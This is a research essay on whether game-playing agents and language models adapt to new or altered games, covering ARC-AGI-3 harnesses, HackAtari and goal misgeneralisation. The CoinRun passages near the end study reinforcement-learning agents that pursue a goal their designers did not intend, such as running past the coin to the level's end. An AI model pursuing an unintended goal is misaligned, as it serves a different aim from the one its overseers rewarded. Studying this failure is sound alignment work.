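Meta-World provides the clearest recent evidence, although the results appear to conflict. After training on 45 kinds of task, MetaBFM had a success rate close to zero on the other five, whether it followed the rewards or inferred a task vector. METTA had a success rate of over 50% on unseen kinds of task. These results can't show which design adapts better, because METTA's agents could see the coordinates of the goal, which MetaBFM had to discover, the two tests used different simulations, and the MetaBFM result comes from a single training run. Polubarov and colleagues, whose agent also struggled on Meta-World without demonstrations, cite earlier arguments that it is unrealistic to expect an agent to adapt to these tasks without extra information.

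Grigsby and colleagues then gave MetaBFM an easier type of new goal: moving the robot's gripper to a hidden point near a place it had already visited while exploring. Across all 50 environments, MetaBFM kept improving well beyond the two attempts per task it had in training when it inferred the task vector, while its other settings did little better than chance. It could learn to reach a new place within its existing range of movement, but not to handle objects as the five unseen tasks required.

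## How well do language-model agents play games whose rules they must find out?

Meta-learning agents are trained on many related tasks, while language models are trained mainly to predict text. A language model can still act as an agent in an unfamiliar game through in-context learning.

### What the examples in a prompt do

Adding examples to an instruction shows what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, and which answer goes with which input. For instance, a prompt about film reviews might include "A delight: positive" and "Two wasted hours: negative".

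Brown and colleagues' terms for prompting GPT-3 covered both learning a new task and recognising a familiar one. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates the two. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from how the inputs and labels look, then applies what it has already learned. In task learning, it learns a new rule from how the examples pair inputs with labels.

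*In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) describes evidence from Min and colleagues that models use examples to recognise a task learned in training. When they replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, performance on some text tasks barely changed. It should have dropped sharply if the models were learning from how inputs and labels were paired.

A model that can ignore how examples pair inputs with answers in a familiar task may still use those pairings in an unfamiliar one. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) tested a case where recalling a familiar task and learning a new one lead to different answers. The prompts contained sums with a disguised operator, such as 51(?)36, and the example answers were always one more than the ordinary total. With no examples, the model replied that it couldn't answer without knowing the rule.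 As the number of examples rose to eight, it first gave ordinary sums and then switched to the new rule.

Weighing the evidence can explain the switch. Suppose the model starts with odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour of ordinary addition over the new rule, and assigns a 10% chance that a printed sum will be one too high even if the rule is addition. Each example is then ten times as likely under the new rule as under addition. After two examples, the odds still favour addition by 1,000 to 1, but after eight they favour the new rule by the same margin.

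*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, a later study by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), found that the two abilities compete during training. The stronger this competition was, the worse the model was at in-context learning.

### When a familiar game gets new payoffs

Altering the rules of a familiar game can help show whether a model is learning the game or only recognising it, because the familiar way to play may now be wrong. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs were years in prison. The prompt stated all the rules. In half of the runs, it swapped the consequences of the two moves, so that "defect" did what "cooperate" normally does. Change 5 in the tournament by Kejriwal and colleagues makes the same swap by exchanging R with P and T with S.

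A model that cooperates because of the payoffs should choose "defect" after the swap. The table shows how often two models chose "defect" (or its equivalent, Y) in the first round, before and after the swap.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, answer only | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | Mistral-Nemo, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
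| Omits the name but keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| Calls the moves X and Y | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models behaved like fixed strategies, even though they had just read the new payoffs. Their written reasoning cited Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating. With neutral labels, the same models mostly adapted. Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen a model's assumptions, because GPT-4o adapted less often with reasoning in the second row. But it adapted more often with reasoning in the third row, and each figure comes from only 20 runs. Both models date from 2024, and Ong did not test newer models trained specifically to reason.

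Models' play suffers much less when only the wording of a game changes. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim with new descriptions, and models played about as well as before. They often recognised the game from its rules. But the familiar strategy is still correct in a disguised game, so this test can't detect the failure that Ong found.

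### Games with no name at all

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, removed the familiar game altogether. They gave a model random tables of numbers, each showing what one player wins from the other for every pair of moves. The model had to propose how often each player should choose each move. If $A$ is the table and $p$ and $q$ are the two players' probabilities, the error is

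$$E=\frac{\max_i (Aq)_i-\min_j (p^{\top}A)_j}{2(\max A-\min A)}.$$

The numerator is the total that the two players could gain by each switching to the best reply. At an equilibrium, neither can gain anything, so the error is zero.

For example, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point if they match and loses one if they don't. If both show each side half the time, the error is zero. If the first always shows heads while the second still shows each side half the time, the numerator is 0 − (−1) = 1 and the error is 1/4. Nie and colleagues count an error below 0.10 as a success, so against the same second player, the first could show heads between 30% and 70% of the time and still succeed.

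The main model tested, the fairly small Qwen3.5-9B, solved textbook games perfectly. Given four tries at each random payoff table, it succeeded on 34% of 2-by-2 games, 18% of 3-by-3 games and 2% of 5-by-5 games. A crude rule that picks the single move with the best worst case succeeded on 72%, 74% and 28%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success on 2-by-2 games to 10%, perhaps because the model copied the pattern of the answers instead of calculating.

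After Nie and colleagues trained the model on solved 2-by-2 and 3-by-3 games, it succeeded on 61% of 5-by-5 games. It could therefore learn a method that worked on larger tables, but it learned through weight updates rather than from the prompt. The test also requires answers in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced valid answers only 8% of the time, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well it reasons.

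People find altered payoffs difficult too. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock earns 4 points for beating scissors, while the other wins earn 3. The ideal strategy is to play rock one-quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors one-quarter of the time, regardless of the last result. Players' next moves depended on the last result in 63 of 126 runs by language models and for 36 of 90 people.

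Playing a new game takes planning as well as an understanding of the rules. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model invent 126 two-player games. Seven language models, including o1, then received the rules and a list of legal moves, and played against agents that had learned each game by self-play. Ordinary models won 7% to 10% of their games. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, won 31% to 36%. Stronger self-play agents beat the same opponents 91% of the time, so the games were winnable. The language models all date from early 2025 or before.

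### Familiar rules in strange positions

A model that can state the rules of a game may not apply them reliably. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules of chess the same and made the positions less familiar. They used common openings, positions after ten random moves by each side, and pieces placed at random. The table shows the share of illegal moves with the models' reasoning set to the minimum.

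| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Across all positions, 14.4% of Claude's answers were not valid chess notation. These made up nearly half of its illegal moves, but the pattern persisted when Pleiss and colleagues checked the same moves in a second notation.

With more reasoning, GPT-5's average loss per move, in hundredths of a pawn, fell from about 850 to 299 in the strangest positions and from about 51 to 12 in common openings. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the average loss in the strangest positions rose from 16 to 25 times that in common openings, but the absolute difference shrank from about 800 to about 290. Their suggestion that reasoning mainly amplifies memory depends heavily on comparing the losses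 as a ratio rather than a difference.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer trained only on chess reliably followed the rules even in very unusual positions.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In all of these tests, the model either reads the rules or already knows them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides neither rules nor a goal. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. From the official prompt, it learns only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply.

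The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game starts with an easy level. Later levels use the same mechanics but add new objects or constraints, as *VISTA* (2026) describes, so an agent has to keep what it has learned. The early levels work a little like the free attempts in meta-learning, except that every action counts towards the score.

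The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent takes $a_l$, its score for the level is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

*Schema* (2026) gives the formula in this form. The foundation's paper prints a version that caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but its text sets the maximum at 115%. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, is

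$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l}\right).$$

An agent can make a fair amount of progress in a game and still get a low score. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and an agent completes only the first three, in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11%.

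The human baseline is also more demanding than it may sound. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game on their first try, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

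The foundation published only 25 of the games to guard against memorisation. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a program can score well on them without adapting.

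The foundation had reason to be careful. In an earlier ARC test, Google's Gemini 3 used the number-to-colour code from ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The foundation believes that models had trained on many similar puzzles, either accidentally or deliberately.

### How one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the benchmark's release, 0.50% according to the paper's April revision. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, which Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, cites as the model's official result. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

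The set-ups use different harnesses. A harness is the program that gives the model the state of the game, here as a grid written out in text, and sends the model's moves back to the game. It also determines how much of the history the model receives. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and it condenses the history when it becomes too long instead of dropping the oldest part.

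OpenAI had pointed out in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol model was doing poorly, that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a large effect too.

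Here are Astra's scores at four of the six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tested.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It adds that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

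Astra has the same weights in both set-ups and is not given the rules in either, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% must come from what it retains from one move to the next. It works out the rules as it plays, and it retains only the discoveries recorded in material it can still read. Under the Standard harness, it is like an RL² agent whose hidden state is partly erased after every move, so the score also measures how well it takes notes. Astra's notes recorded positions, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand of its own.

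Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports independent researchers' warnings that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation. For ARC-AGI-3, the differences ARC Prize describes concern memory, not hints about how to play. But a harness can contain such hints. In the foundation's early tests, a harness built with knowledge of three public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different game. Because Strands Agents used its own harness, which could contain such hints, its claim that Opus 5 reached 99.95% is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's result.

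Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need more exploration than people.

### Finding the rules and using them

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't distinguish an agent's failure to discover the rules from a failure to use them. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Its 70 games consist of short strings of text, with hidden rules and goals. In one game, for example, the rule is that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many of the games include a sandbox for experiments, and agents aren't penalised for exploring within the step limit.

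Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When the prompt also described the rules, but gave no advice on strategy, it won 69. Nearly all the difficulty was therefore in discovering the rules. The result also shows that a strong model can often play a new game well from a written description. The 2025 models in the study by Verma and colleagues could not do this.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with 50 wins. At least one person won each game on a first attempt, but the players were mostly puzzle enthusiasts, so 70 out of 70 isn't a typical human score. Most models played each game only once.

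Battleday and colleagues also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into their own text format. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people, although its official ARC-AGI-3 score at release was 0.40%. They argue that visual perception accounts for part of the difficulty of the original games. The foundation's paper argues the opposite, because models could solve some of the original games with a suitable harness. But that harness let the model run code on its past observations. The model receives each grid as text, so the code may have helped it locate objects as well as remember what had happened. The translated versions also keep the full history of play visible, so neither comparison separates the difficulty of interpreting the grid from that of remembering earlier play.

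### Generalisation or broad training?

Astra's result is strong evidence that it can adapt to games it has never seen. The semi-private games were not public and their rules differ from those of the public games, so a model that had only memorised solutions would have had none to retrieve. Random play almost never solves the later levels of these games. Astra also needed fewer actions than people, so it can't have succeeded by trying everything.

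The alternative explanation is that Astra's training densely covered this kind of game. Astra appeared six months after the public games, and the foundation warns in its paper that developers could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them. A hidden game might then be new only in the way a new Procgen level is. The earlier ARC puzzles make this a serious possibility, and testing on more games of the same format can't rule it out.

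It is also unclear whether language models reason or recall in ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they reason, partly because each model has a distinctive style and explains its moves in terms of its opponent's behaviour. But different training could also produce different styles, and Ong's models gave fluent explanations for ignoring the payoffs they were shown.

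The two explanations are partly compatible, because RL² also gets its ability to adapt from practice on many tasks, and it does learn the new task. The important question is how far this ability extends beyond the tasks it practised. One result suggests that success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't automatically carry over to other benchmarks. An agent system that runs Opus 5 had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness. Those tests ended before Astra's release. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

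Broad training should help least when a new game contradicts a familiar one, because the model's experience then favours the wrong move. ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests this, because its designers avoided any resemblance to existing games. An agent could do very well on it and still wrongly cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with swapped payoffs.

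## Do trained agents keep their skill when a familiar game is altered?

Researchers can stop an agent's training, which makes it a fixed strategy, then change the game it learned and see how well it plays. Unlike Tit-for-Tat, the agent learned its rule from one version of the game, so the rule may depend on details that happened to stay constant during training.

### Atari games with edited memory

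In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made variations of Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs, because the games' source code isn't public. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 variations of over 30 games. Most should make the game easier, or at least no harder, so that an agent's failure can't be blamed on added difficulty.

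In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent moves up if the ball is above its paddle and down if the ball is below, so its height roughly indicates the ball's. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents use this cue to position their own paddle. HackAtari removes the cue by holding the opponent still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. It reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and keeps resetting the opponent to its previous height until the agent has returned the ball. The ball moves as before.

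A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first player to reach 21 points wins. Agents trained with PPO typically scored 18 in the original game, equivalent to winning 21–3. Against the opponent that stands still, they scored −15, equivalent to losing 21–6.

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, with 200 million frames of each, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. The table shows some of their raw scores before and after a game was changed. Each score is an average of the middle half of the results, which reduces the effect of a few unusual results.

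| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: blocks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
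| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Many of the drops are very large, but scores do not always fall. PPO's score fell in 26 of the 32 variations, sometimes only slightly, and rose in the other six. In Star Gunner, one change multiplied the scores of DQN and IMPALA by four or five but cut PPO's by 86%.

IMPALA held up best, and its average over the variations stayed above that of professional human players, though it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The paper credits the agent's network design in one place and its training algorithm in another. It also contradicts itself about whether PPO used a similar network, so comparing the two agents can't show which explanation is right.

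Other agents receive information about the objects on the screen, such as their positions, instead of raw pixels. Colour changes barely affected these object-centred agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in their scores. The most robust were SCoBots, which choose their actions with decision trees. Their scores fell by about 20% overall, and by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

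### Was the comparison with people fair?

To check that the variations were easy, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online (another passage of the paper gives 134). The study covered 15 games, and each person played one game and one variation of it. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, then played the variation for 15 minutes.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that tiredness may explain part of the drop in Ms. Pac-Man, or that people had learned a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze.

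The comparison favours people in several ways. They could learn throughout their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents were frozen. They also played it last, so some of their improvement may have come from up to half an hour of earlier practice. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them.

The way they calculate improvement also favours beginners. If $M$ is a player's score in the original game, $R$ is the score of random play, and $M'$ and $R'$ are the same scores in the variation, then

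$$\text{change}=\frac{(M'-R')-(M-R)}{|M-R|}.$$

A 20-point gain is a 200% improvement for a beginner who started 10 points above random play, but only a 7% improvement for an expert who started 300 points above it. In Pong, DQN already scored 19 out of a possible 21, so an agent could hardly improve.

Letting the agents train for 15 minutes would not make the comparison fair, because that is only about 54,000 frames, or 0.03% of their original training, and deep reinforcement learning usually requires far more. A fairer test of zero-shot generalisation would compare the frozen agents with each person's first attempt at the variation. A second group of people who played the original game throughout would show how much of people's improvement came from practice.

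The study supports the claim that most of the variations are easy for a person to learn. It doesn't show that people can cope with them zero-shot, because it didn't test that. But an agent that wins at Pong 21–3 and then loses 21–6 because its opponent stopped moving has learned something fragile, regardless of how people would do.

### When training in the altered game is worse

An agent trained in an altered game sometimes scores worse there than one trained in the original game, as Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect*. The title refers to the idea that a tennis player might prepare better for a windy outdoor match by practising indoors.

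They rebuilt Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on small grids, which allowed them to list every state of the game and the probability of moving from each state to every other. They then added noise to these probabilities. In a game with $|S|$ states, the probability $p_{ij}$ of going from state $i$ to state $j$ after a given action becomes

$$p'_{ij}=\frac{|S|\,p_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_j\delta_{ij}}.$$

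Each $\delta_{ij}$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. In one illustration, a ghost that used to make each of two possible moves 50% of the time now makes each 45% of the time. In the remaining 10% of cases, the game jumps to a state that the ordinary rules don't allow.

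For each altered game, Bono and colleagues trained some agents without noise and others with it, then tested both groups with noise. The agents used either Q-learning or SARSA, two similar algorithms that store a separate value for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents. On the hardest Pac-Man grid, the agents trained without noise did better at both noise levels and with both algorithms. In Pong and Breakout, they did as well or better.

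The effect also appeared with more meaningful changes. Agents trained against ordinary ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones. But on some Pac-Man grids, training in the altered game worked better, as one would expect. The study's 60 game variations also include versions without noise.

Bono and colleagues explain the difference by what the agents explored. They counted the combinations of state and action tried only by agents trained with noise or only by those trained without it. These were more common in the games where training with noise worked better, which suggests that the agents trained without noise had missed something they needed. Where both kinds of agent had explored much the same combinations, training without noise worked as well or better.

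They also report that this count correlates with the advantage of training without noise, at 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. By their definitions, a positive correlation means that training without noise did better when exploration differed more. This is the opposite of their explanation, though one of the definitions may be printed the wrong way round.

A simpler explanation for much of the effect may be that training with noise makes experience less reliable without teaching the agent much that is useful. The noise is new in every game, so an agent can't learn to predict it. It is also zero on average, so the best way to play may hardly change. If so, the advantage of training without noise should shrink with longer training, because in a fixed environment Q-learning eventually finds the best policy if it tries everything often enough. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that their results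 may not extend to deep reinforcement learning or to the real world.

### Planning agents with the wrong simulator

Some agents play a game without training on it. At each step, they try out possible moves in a simulator and make the most promising one. In *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues tested six such agents, including winners of the 2014 and 2015 General Video Game AI competitions. Each agent played four games 500 times under each set of conditions, with 40 milliseconds for every decision.

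Three of the conditions replaced a quarter of the chosen actions with random ones, in the game, in the simulator, or in both. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Agent | No noise | Noise in both | Noise in the game only | Noise in the simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89.0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 63.8 |
| YBCRIBER | 89.4 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| OLMCTS | 82.5 | 74.8 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
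| Return42 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| RHGA | 78.1 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 57.0 |
| YOLOBOT | 72.7 | 53.7 | 49.8 | 64.1 |

OLETS fell from first without noise to last with noise in both places, while OLMCTS, a sample program supplied with the competition software, rose from joint fourth to first. The rankings exaggerate some differences because they are based on each agent's position in each game. With noise in both places, YBCRIBER ranked third even though it won the smallest share of games.

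Pérez-Liébana and colleagues observe that agents with simpler ways of evaluating a position coped better with noise. But RHGA evaluates positions the same way as OLMCTS and did much worse, so the search method must matter too. OLMCTS averages the results of many simulated continuations, while RHGA looks for one good sequence of seven actions and OLETS judges a position largely by its best continuation. A plan that depends on every move going right is more likely to fail when a quarter of the moves are random.

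The experiment also helps to separate the effect of a harder game from that of outdated knowledge. When the game was noisy and the simulator was not, OLETS's win rate was 49 percentage points lower than without noise. Giving it a correct simulator reduced this drop to 39 points. For all six agents, more than half of the drop remained with a correct simulator. But OLMCTS still won three-quarters of its noisy games with the same information, so the game was winnable and much of OLETS's drop came from how it planned.

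An agent can get worse even without any change to the game. In another test, the simulator reduced each score by 10% for every step the agent looked ahead. The conditions for winning stayed the same, but YBCRIBER's win rate fell from 89% to 56%, while OLMCTS improved slightly.

### Running past the coin

An agent can also keep its skill in an altered game but use it to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

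When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

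The training rewards could not determine which goal the agent learned, because "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward on every level. Adding more levels of the same kind would not have changed this. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier to learn with their network and training method, or provides more frequent feedback.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the game *CoinRun* with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. It got the coin 59.1% of the time. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin 55.5% of the time because it was often on the way. The trained agent's 3.6-point advantage may therefore come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and holes, not from aiming for the coin.

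"Go to the right" describes only part of what the agent learned. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible there. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor behaved as if the goal was to go right, while the critic's estimates fitted the goal of reaching the wall.

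Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is right. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, which the training rewards didn't indicate.

### Making the intended goal matter

Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, and moving it more often helped further. This is surprising because the incentive to learn the right goal was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still got it by chance on 55.5% of the altered levels, it would miss the coin on only 0.9% of all training levels. At 10 points per coin, it would score 9.91 on average instead of 10.

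*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to find the coin anywhere after training with it only at varying positions in the last 20% of the level. But a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

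Training that selects levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's, should help give rare levels more weight. An agent that misses the coin has a regret of 10 on that level, even if the miss lowers its overall average by less than 0.1. But this can work only if the level generator can move the coin. If the coin is always at the end, an agent that simply runs to the end has no regret.

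Armstrong and colleagues instead used ACE, a proprietary method developed by their company, Aligned AI. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins but received no rewards. ACE then produced two possible reward functions, roughly "get the coin" and "go to the right", and a person chose the right one after seeing an example of each. After further training with that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. An agent that pursued both goals, with no human choosing between them, got it in 65.4%.

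Both agents trained on the altered game, so this isn't zero-shot generalisation. The agent also missed more than a quarter of the coins. Without a comparison with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, it is hard to tell how many of those misses came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than lack of skill. A later proposal, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), uses feedback from a language model instead of a person. In either case, the feedback has to provide information that the original rewards did not.

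### Why did the score fall?

A lower score in an altered game can mean that the game is harder, that the agent relied on a shortcut, or that training left its goal undetermined. Training a second agent on the altered game helps to separate the first possibility from the other two. Let $\pi$ be the policy trained on the original game and $\pi'$ the policy trained in the same way on the altered game. If $R$ is a policy's average score in the original game and $R'$ is its average score in the altered one, then

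$$R(\pi)-R'(\pi)=\big[R(\pi)-R'(\pi')\big]+\big[R'(\pi')-R'(\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket estimates how much harder the game has become, and the second estimates how many points the agent loses because it trained on the old version. Suppose an agent's score falls from 90 to 30, and an agent trained on the altered game scores 50. Of the 60 points lost, 40 come from the harder game (90 − 50) and 20 from the outdated policy (50 − 30).

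This control is reliable only if the second agent plays the altered game well. In the experiments by Bono and colleagues, training on the altered game sometimes produced the weaker player, which would make the second bracket negative and the game seem harder than it is. Using the best score that any known player achieves in the altered game is safer. Blüml and colleagues relied mainly on people for this, but training agents on HackAtari's variations is also practical because they run about as fast as the original games.

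If the second bracket is large, scoring the agent on other possible goals can help distinguish a shortcut from a misgeneralised goal. The CoinRun agent does badly at getting coins but well at reaching the end of the level, so its skill has survived. The Pong agent loses its ability to return the ball and doesn't appear to do anything else well. A simple program that ignores the intended goal is also needed for comparison, because a competent agent may achieve that goal by accident, as the 55.5% result in CoinRun shows.

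Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal test of whether an agent has kept its skill. It calculates how probable the agent's moves would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, and compares this with how probable they would be under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for its target's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorised its route and got lost when it started from a new place. The calculation is impractical in larger games.

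Kangaroo is harder to classify. The player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her baby. Removing the monkeys makes the way to the baby safe, yet the PPO agents typically scored zero. Blüml and colleagues say the agents prefer attacking enemies to rescuing the baby, and treat this as a misaligned goal. But punching monkeys earned points in the original game, so the agents had learned what the rewards encouraged. They may have had little practice at reaching the baby, in which case they failed because they lacked the skill. Training new agents without the monkeys would show whether the method can learn the rescue. Watching how the old agents behave without monkeys would help to show whether they can't find their way to the baby or are still searching for enemies to punch.

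## Why is the robustness of a fixed strategy a different question?

To test the robustness of a fixed strategy, an experimenter changes the game, leaves the strategy as it was, and records its score. Freezing a Pong agent and then altering the game is much the same kind of test as entering Tit-for-Tat in a tournament with new payoffs. Researchers studying zero-shot and few-shot generalisation also measure scores in unfamiliar games, but they use the scores to choose something, usually a way to train an agent.

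### Four questions in formulas

Let $R(\pi,M)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in game $M$. Let $M_0$ be the original game and $M_1,\dots,M_K$ its changed versions. Someone who studies a fixed strategy wants to know

$$R(\pi,M_0),\ R(\pi,M_1),\ \dots,\ R(\pi,M_K).$$

The question for a fixed strategy is how much it earns in each version of the game. Kejriwal and colleagues measure robustness this way, but they use shares of the points rather than the points themselves.

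A designer who fears the worst can choose the policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\ R(\pi,M).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of games that the designer considers possible. The formula identifies the policy whose lowest return across these games is highest. Finding this policy is the aim of robust reinforcement learning, which Kirk and colleagues count as one problem within the wider field of generalisation.

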